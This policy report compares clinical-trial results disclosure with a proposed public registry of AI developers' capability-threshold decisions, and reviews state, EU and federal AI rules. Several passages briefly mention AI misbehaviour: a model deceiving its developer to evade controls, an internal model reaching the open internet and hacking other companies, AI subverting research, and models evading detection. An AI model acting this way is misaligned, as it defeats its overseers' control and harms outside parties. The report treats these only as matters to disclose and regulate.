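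The condition for a delay is easy to meet. According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, the sponsor only has to be seeking approval or be a company that "may at a future date seek" it. DeVito and colleagues found 666 trials with delay certificates in September 2019, about 14 percent of the trials that would otherwise have been due.

### How many sponsors comply

DeVito and colleagues checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 and found that fewer than half had met the deadline. DeVito and Goldacre repeated the count sixteen months later in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* (2021). More recently, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) put the share of missing results at 29.6 percent, while an independent tracker put it at 21.5 percent, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than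 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026).

| US trials with results due | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| 4,209 trials, September 2019 | 40.9 percent | 63.8 percent |
| 8,863 trials, January 2021 | 39.5 percent | 68.8 percent |
| FDA's estimate, 2026 | Not given | 70.4 percent |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | Not given | 78.5 percent |

The share of trials reported at all has risen, but sponsors may not have become more willing to report. As the law gets older, more of the trials counted have been overdue for years, so their sponsors have had longer to catch up. This extra time doesn't affect the share reported on time, which did not improve between 2019 and 2021.

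The two estimates for 2026 differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, says the FDA has to examine each trial's files to find out. ClinicalTrials.gov had information on more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but the law doesn't cover most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

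Experienced sponsors reported results on time much more often. In 2021, 66.5 percent of trials in the top quarter, ranked by how many trials their sponsor had registered, had on-time results, compared with 19.4 percent in the bottom quarter. Companies also reported on time more often than universities and hospitals. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst in 2019, with 31.4 percent on time.

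Europe's record is similar. DeVito and colleagues cite a 49.5 percent compliance rate under European Union rules in 2018. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), sponsors in France had posted results within three years for 69 percent of private-sector trials completed in 2021, but for only 21 percent of public-sector trials. European sponsors can also be fined for breaking the rules, but this rarely happens.

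### Fines that nobody has paid

The 2017 rule allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that by September 2019, the FDA could have collected over $4 billion. TranspariMED reported in 2026 that the FDA had still not imposed any fines.

The FDA first sends the sponsor a preliminary letter, which gives it 30 days to fix the problem. The agency sent 232 of these letters between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The next step is a formal notice of noncompliance. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists eight recipients since 2021 and no penalties. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential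 Noncompliance* dates Duchesnay's preliminary letter to March 2026 and Addex's to July 2025, so the formal notices came about seven and fifteen months later, long after the 30 days had ended.

A sponsor whose results are a year late could be fined $4.4 million at the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day. But if it puts the chance of a fine at one in a thousand, the expected fine is about $4,400, which may be less than the cost of preparing the results.

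The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it aimed for voluntary compliance and focused on the highest-risk trials. It has since kept this approach. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, when campaigners petitioned the agency to send at least 250 preliminary letters a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices, it agreed to publish the preliminary letters but refused to commit to fines.

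In March 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. The number of trials covered in that one day was about thirteen times the number of preliminary letters the FDA had sent in thirteen years. TranspariMED had suggested the idea and expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because similar reminders from European regulators worked well. Critics quoted by TranspariMED worry that the emails are mostly symbolic and want the FDA to impose fines.

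### What changed behaviour

The journals' rule has the best evidence behind it. Registrations jumped within months of the journals' deadline, although the 1997 law had been in force for years. DeVito and Goldacre found that 88.4 percent of covered trials were registered on time, more than twice the share that reported results on time. The law requires both, but the journals require only registration. Registering is also less work than reporting, and sponsors do it before they know whether the results will be embarrassing, so the journals' rule can't explain the whole difference.

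A legal duty probably helps even without fines. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90 percent of the universities' due trials had no results on the US registry in 2020. US law covered only four of these. Among all trials that the law did cover, sponsors had reported results for almost 69 percent by January 2021. But this comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because the UK universities may have posted results on a European registry or in journals instead.

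The effect of public league tables is less clear. Since 2018, the Bennett Institute at Oxford has run a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that ranks sponsors, lists every overdue trial and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The share of results reported on time stopped rising in July 2018, a few months after the site opened. That share might have fallen without the site, but nobody has shown this. Still, the institute found thousands of overdue trials at little cost, which the FDA had not done publicly.

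Sponsors comply best when they can't complete a step without meeting the requirement. Of the trials with full results on the registry, 99.1 percent also had the required protocol and analysis plan, while only 3.1 percent of trials without results had any such documents. Similarly, RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports that for nearly nine out of ten drugs, companies completed the follow-up studies that the FDA requested at approval, and that most of the results became public. These companies had a product on the market and needed to stay on good terms with the FDA.

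Sponsors also have a reason never to declare a trial finished if doing so starts the deadline for disclosing results. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research showing that some investigators deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosure.

### A registry of threshold decisions

A registry for AI developers could count disclosure deadlines from the date a model enters large-scale internal use, because that is when it can begin to speed up research. Large-scale use has to be defined by a numerical threshold that a reviewer can check in the company's records, such as the first week in which 100 employees use the model or in which it consumes 1 percent of the company's research computing. Without a number, a developer could call any use a "pilot".

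The one-year deadline for trials would be far too long here, since the time horizons METR measures now grow about tenfold a year. The deadlines below are shorter, and they all run from the first day of large-scale use so that the developer can't postpone them by declaring its assessment unfinished.

| Day | What the developer must have filed |
|---|---|
| 7 | Responsible person, model identifier, framework version and the threshold's exact wording |
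| 14 | The test plan or its hash, before any scored test |
| 60 | The decision: crossed, not crossed or cannot rule out |
| 90 | The result of every planned test, including abandoned ones, and any dissent |
| 120 | The outside reviewer's report, or a statement that there was no outside review |
| 180 | Anything withheld for commercial reasons |

Day 120 is realistic because METR published its review of Anthropic's August decision on a similar schedule. If day 60 passes without a decision, the registry would mark the entry "overdue" and treat the decision as "cannot rule out". The developer would then gain little by staying silent, especially if its framework requires precautions after a "cannot rule out" decision.

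The registry should accept a decision only if the developer has filled in every field, including those for dissent and outside review. The developer could still write "none", but its staff would know whether that was true. The registry should also keep every earlier version and let anyone download the data, so that outsiders can compile their own rankings.

The entry below is fictional, as are the company and all the figures.

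| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | TD-2027-014 |
| Developer | Larkfield AI; responsible person: the chief scientist |
| Model | "Heron 3", unreleased; hash of the weights filed on 5 March 2027 |
| Large-scale use began | 1 March 2027, when 140 employees used it in one week |
| Framework | Version 2.3, effective 10 January 2027 |
| Threshold | AI capabilities improve at twice the 2023–2024 rate, with automation a substantial cause |
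| Tests planned | Trend on a named capabilities index; 160 unpublished research tasks; survey of 120 research staff. Hash of the full plan filed on 12 March |
| Changes | 2 April: replaced 20 tasks that had appeared in the training data; scored tests had not begun |
| Decision | 28 April (day 58): cannot rule out |
| Main result | Progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate; 95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.2 |
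| What follows | Security measures for a crossed threshold apply until the next decision |
| Dissent | Two of the nine people consulted would have chosen "crossed", because the index contains few research tasks |
| Outside review | Six weeks, with access to the model and raw scores; agrees with the decision. Published on 24 June (day 115) |
| Withheld | Training compute, until 28 August (day 180). According to the reviewer, it makes a crossing look slightly more likely |

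This entry shows that Larkfield changed its tasks before it knew the results, that two people disagreed for a stated reason, and that the withheld figure suggests a threshold was crossed. A short announcement might omit these details. The entry also gives 29 August as the deadline for publishing the figure, so anyone can see if Larkfield is late.

Larkfield can delay publishing the compute figure but not the decision. In clinical trials, a delay certificate postpones all the results, sometimes for years. A registry for threshold decisions should allow delays only for individual items, and each item should be delayed only once, until a fixed date. If publishing an item would still be dangerous after 180 days, the outside reviewer could confirm this and say whether the item supports the decision.

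### Where the analogy is weak

An AI registry would be easier to check because there are only a handful of leading developers, so it would have few entries. DeVito and colleagues needed software to search 316,342 trials, while one person could read every threshold decision. Large AI companies also resemble the experienced trial sponsors who comply best. But if one of five developers refused to take part, a large share of the most capable models could be missing. A ranking of five companies would also put little pressure on the one in fourth place if the others were almost as bad.

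A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but developers may update their models every week. If five developers had to open an entry for each weekly version, the registry would receive 260 entries a year, most containing almost no new information. Instead, a developer could open a new entry when a model in large-scale use scores at least 5 points higher on its capabilities index than the model in the last entry. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the developer would open an entry roughly every 130 days, or every 65 days if the rate doubles. Entries should also be no more than 180 days apart, and a gain of 10 percentage points on the developer's own research test should trigger a new one. This second trigger would cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, whose lead was much larger on research problems than on the general index.

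Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem. A drug company can usually patent its product before a trial, so competitors who read the entry can't simply copy the drug. An AI developer has much less protection for a new training method. Competitors can learn that a new model exists even from the date its entry opens. The registry could let a developer seal the model's name and description for 90 days and publish only the company, the date and a hash. Competitors would still learn how often the developer finishes new models, but that seems acceptable if it makes a missing decision noticeable.

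Outsiders also need a way to find models that a developer never registered. An ethics committee has to approve most trials before they begin, so auditors can compare the committee's records with the registry. Nobody outside an AI company has to approve the internal use of a model, so an outside reviewer would have to compare the registry with the company's computing records, and could ask staff which models they use.

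The moral case for disclosure also differs. Patients agree to take risks in a trial partly so that others can learn from it, and Prescrire bases the duty to publish partly on respect for them. The people whom a wrong threshold decision could harm are mostly outside the company and never agreed to the risk, which is arguably a stronger reason to inform them. But they are not an identifiable group and signed no consent forms, so the only promise they can point to is the developer's own framework.

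A registry also can't make a vague threshold precise. If a trial's entry lists deaths after twelve months as an outcome, a reader can check whether the results include them. But when a threshold refers only to "substantially" faster progress, a developer could file every item on time and still be free to decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Who could act as gatekeeper

AI developers publish their own system cards, so journals can't enforce disclosure by refusing to publish them. Journals succeeded in getting clinical trials registered because investigators badly wanted to publish, registering was easy, and an editor could check a registration in a minute. The editors also acted together, so an investigator couldn't avoid the requirement by going to another leading journal. Any substitute for journals in AI would need similar advantages.

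Large buyers such as governments, banks and hospital groups could refuse to sign a contract with a developer that has an overdue registry entry. The condition should cover all of a developer's entries, because the model that matters most may never go on sale. A buyer acting alone might have to settle for a worse model, so buyers would need to agree on the rule in advance, as journal editors did with trial registration.

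Insurers could charge more for liability cover when a developer's decisions are late or lack outside review. They already have reasons to ask for confidential information, and could see items the registry does not publish. But a rich developer might pay the higher premium or insure itself. Insurers may also exclude the worst catastrophes from their policies, and would then have little reason to care about the decisions that matter most.

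Stock exchanges could require companies to keep their entries up to date as a condition of listing. Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus that it had crossed its threshold, which suggests that the legal risk of misleading investors can lead companies to disclose information. An exchange could check for overdue entries automatically. However, it has no power over private companies, and it might hesitate to suspend a large one because that would hurt the shareholders it is supposed to protect. Investors also need to know what affects the share price, and a danger to the public may not affect it.

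An AI statute could give a regulator power over every developer in its jurisdiction. The FDA's experience suggests that large fines do little if officials have to build a case for each one and can choose not to. A smaller fine might work better if it started automatically on day 61, when a decision became overdue. At $50,000 a day, a decision 30 days late would cost the developer $1.5 million. A rich developer might still pay, so the regulator could also make something the developer needs conditional on compliance. US health authorities can withhold government grants, which Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial* lists among the possible sanctions. AI companies depend less on grants, but many want government contracts.

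METR and other outside evaluators could act without any new law by declining to contribute to a system card unless the model has a registry entry and the developer has no overdue decisions. Developers value these contributions because they make a system card more credible. But evaluators depend on developers for access and would lose it if a developer preferred to publish without them. They would have more leverage if several adopted the same rule on the same day and large buyers asked for their reports.

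## Existing disclosure law and the rules that could be added

California and New York have both passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. The laws still matter for threshold decisions because they require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it.

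### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, their capability thresholds, their use of outside evaluators, and how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

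A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon such as a biological one, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Automating research is not on this list, so a research threshold has legal force mainly when the developer includes it in its framework.

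Suppose a developer wrongly decides that an internal model has not crossed its threshold. The developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties, so the public learns nothing at first. It must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must review reports of safety incidents, but the law does not require it to review these summaries or authorize it to demand the evidence behind them.

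If the developer later releases the model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law allows a developer to involve none. A reader of either document would be unlikely to notice a flaw like the one in Anthropic's February survey, where the lowest answer option covered everything below 50 percent.

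These duties may not cover some models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that the company trained most of its 2026 releases with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure counts computing as the law does, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included, most of those releases are not "frontier models" under the law, however much research they can do. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition.

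SB 53 bans materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of frontier models and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim that a threshold was not crossed could still be illegal. A violation would be hard to prove, especially when the framework makes the threshold depend on the developer's own determination.

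Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures.

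The duty to follow one's own framework also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. The state can fine a developer for ignoring a score of 85 percent on a named test if the developer promised to treat that score as crossing a threshold. A developer that promises only to weigh all the evidence can hardly break that promise.

### Who can speak up in California

An employee is the most likely person to reveal a false claim that a threshold has not been crossed. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. A misleading statement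 about a threshold could count as a violation.

In a lawsuit, once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

Outside evaluators are not among the protected recipients, so this part of the law does not cover contacts with METR like those at issue in Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI. Researchers with no role in risk management, who may know best how much work the agents do, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

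Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Crossing a threshold does not count as an incident, and most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. IFP concludes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

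### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers therefore had no duties under it at the end of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, as enacted in December 2025, required a yearly audit by an independent third party, with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals that text and does not replace the audit requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation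 and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The required frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's.

The act has no whistleblower section, but it goes further than SB 53 in other respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. They must send their summaries of internal risk to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may pass the summaries to the attorney general.

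The office can also write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to require developers to file each threshold decision with its test plan, without a new statute. Until it does, a wrong finding that a model has not crossed a threshold would be about as hard to notice in New York as in California.

New York penalises missing paperwork more predictably than misleading claims. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement, mostly about its ownership and contacts, to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. If it fails to file one, the office can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. To penalise a misleading threshold decision, the attorney general has to sue.

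### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model before they put it on the European market. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. California and New York only require a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators.

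The AI Act lets the European Commission request documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer for supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

However, the main duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model it uses only for its own research has not crossed a threshold, officials might not see that conclusion until the developer sells the model or a successor.

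### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for self-improvement. OpenAI says it will use the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond legal requirements.

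The legal document lists self-improvement as one source of "loss of control", a risk with three tiers. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. Under a literal reading, a model that did excellent research but could not hide its actions would stay below Tier 2. No tier's definition includes the pace of AI progress, so a fivefold acceleration, which can make a model Critical under the Preparedness Framework, would not by itself change the model's tier.

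OpenAI sets some test scores in advance, but its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. A developer could follow such a framework faithfully and still publish a careless finding that a model has not crossed a threshold.

The document also says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is the safer response to weak evidence. OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A reviewer should ask for these records because they state in advance what would lead OpenAI to reconsider.

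### Proposals in Congress

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, licensed organisations would audit developers and judge both whether their frameworks were adequate and whether the developers followed them. An auditor could therefore object to a threshold too vague to test. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the largest developers would face two audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the penalty applied to each day of a misleading decision, 180 days could cost a developer up to $180 million.

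The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it before New York's new office had written any rules, the office could lose its chance to require threshold decisions.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from this draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits among the bill's requirements, which vary with the size of the developer. According to IFP, developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Commerce would receive roughly what California receives now, but auditors would have checked some of the work behind it.

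The AI Incident Reporting Act, also from June, comes closest to requiring notice of a crossing. As IFP quotes it, the bill covers internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research "when unprompted". The words "when unprompted" could exempt most research agents, since a person usually gives them a goal. A developer might therefore have nothing to report even if agents did all its research, as long as they were acting on instructions.

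Developers have also proposed rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In October, Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from developers as long as it did not depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. An evaluator who found only that the pace of AI progress had doubled would apparently not have to report it under that provision.

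Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credits Anthropic's draft bill with some provisions on automated research but criticises it for letting evaluators certify themselves. The draft would also never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the bill.

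IFP wants developers to publish much more about automated research, including how they divide their computing power, how often people intervene in AI work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But it opposes making these disclosures compulsory, and would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. That leaves a gap for threshold decisions, because a developer that wants to hide an acceleration could withhold the figures that would reveal it.

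### Five ways to require disclosure

A legislature could leave disclosure to developers, or require confidential filings with a government, a signed opinion from an outside reviewer (attestation), entries in a public registry, or the release of all artifacts. The ratings below assume about five leading developers.

| Regime | Errors it would catch | Cost | Leak risk | Speed | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
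| Voluntary reports | Faults visible in what the developer chooses to publish | Low | Low | Fast, if the developer wants to publish | Weak; limited to misleading statements |
| Confidential filing | Missing decisions, and contradictions between filings | Moderate; officials need technical skill | Moderate; one office holds every developer's secrets | Up to three months' wait under a quarterly rule | Strong only if officials can demand evidence |
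| Outside attestation | Weak tests, wrong analysis and some omitted evidence | High | Moderate; low if the material stays on site | One to four months | Strong if the law requires it and someone else picks the reviewer |
| Public registry | Late or missing decisions, and changed tests or thresholds | Low | Low to moderate | Days for an entry, two months for a decision | Strong on deadlines, weak on truth |
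| Full release of artifacts | Most errors in the tests, but not work the developer left out | Very high | Very high | Slow to prepare, then fast | Easy to check, but hard to get into law |

Anthropic's February survey shows how the regimes differ. The company's voluntary report gave the result but did not mention the flaw in the answer options. A confidential summary would probably have repeated the result. METR, as an outside reviewer, found the flaw because it saw the questionnaire. A registry that required the questionnaire in advance would have let anyone find the flaw before any employee answered. A full release would also have revealed it, but only after the decision.

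Confidential filings are useful for verification only if the government has competent staff to check them. IFP proposes a budget of $84 million and 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. That is about $457,000 per person, so ten people to examine threshold decisions would cost about $4.6 million a year.

Quarterly filing is also slow. A developer that started using a new model the day after filing would not have to mention it for three months. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models could by then complete tasks about 1.8 times as long.

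Releasing all the tasks would contaminate them for the next model, so the developer would need a new test for every decision. If it released only retired tasks, outsiders could check old decisions but not current ones.

### Which figures could be public

Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their 14 proposed metrics of research automation would be. They suggest that governments collect four of them confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals: AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverted research, computing by purpose, and the capital share. The table uses their ratings to sort all 14, but its choice of who would receive each metric goes beyond what they propose.

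| Recipient | Metrics | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Public, for each company | Scores on research tests; staff surveys | Low |
| Public, for each company, without details | Trials comparing people and AI; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; misalignment tests; researchers' time by activity | Low to moderate |
| Public, pooled across companies | Gains in computing efficiency; capital share; number of subversion incidents | From low to moderate up to moderate to high |
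| Government or outside reviewer only | Defects in AI work; headcount by team and performance; detailed AI permissions | Moderate to high |
| Government or outside reviewer only | AI use in high-stakes decisions; computing by purpose | High |

The ratings measure what a company could lose by publishing a figure, not how much a reviewer needs it. Companies can easily publish staff surveys, but these are weak evidence of whether AI progress has doubled. To separate the effect of automation from that of extra computing power, a reviewer needs the breakdown of computing power by purpose, which is one of the two most sensitive metrics. If a law made only the harmless figures public, readers could not check an acceleration threshold themselves, and someone they trusted would have to see the rest.

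Pooling companies' figures protects the companies but hides a large change at any one of them. Suppose AI makes 10 percent of the high-stakes decisions at each of five developers, and the share then jumps to 60 percent at one of them. The average rises only to 20 percent, the same result as if every company had doubled its use. Pooled figures can therefore show a trend across the industry, but they cannot be used to check one company's decision.

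Pooling also needs enough companies to keep each one's figure private. If five developers have an average capital share of 80 percent and one knows its own is 90 percent, it can work out that the other four average 77.5 percent. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Compulsory disclosure would take time from the people best able to find real problems. A safety team might have to prepare separate documents for California, New York, Brussels and eventually Washington while also testing the next model. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by accepting the same document in every jurisdiction. California and New York already accept a system card as the transparency report, and both can accept an equivalent federal incident report.

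The reviews would cost companies of this size relatively little. Two reviews a year with as much staff time as METR's autumn assessment would cost about $320,000, less than 0.1 percent of $500 million in revenue. Rerunning 40 expensive research tasks for each review could add $4 million, or 0.8 percent, so the law should allow cheaper samples.

Protecting secrets is harder, since rivals and foreign governments would read whatever developers published. IFP argues that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial concerns. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies lack. IFP's argument is persuasive for a company's survey results but less so for the source of a sudden gain in efficiency, which may be what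 a reviewer most needs to see.

Confidential filing doesn't remove that danger, because an office holding every developer's secrets would be a more attractive target than any single company. Developers could instead file their verdicts and hashes of the evidence, and keep the evidence on their own premises. Officials would have to travel there to check it, which would be slower but much safer.

Published numbers can also look more exact than they are. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define tasks differently, and that automating one last bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. If AI does 90 percent of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research can become at most 10 times as fast. Raising AI's share to 99 percent raises that limit to 100 times. A law should therefore require companies to publish the definition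 and range of uncertainty with every figure, and should not tie penalties to a single percentage.

Finally, companies and auditors may learn to satisfy the rules without finding anything out. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects self-certified auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Licensing auditors would help, but even a licensed auditor has a reason to please the client that chooses and pays it.

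A regulator could counter this by assigning the auditors and having a second team repeat one audit in five, chosen at random. An auditor that cut corners on ten audits would then have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them repeated. With five developers and two audits each per year, the regulator would pay for about two repeat audits a year.
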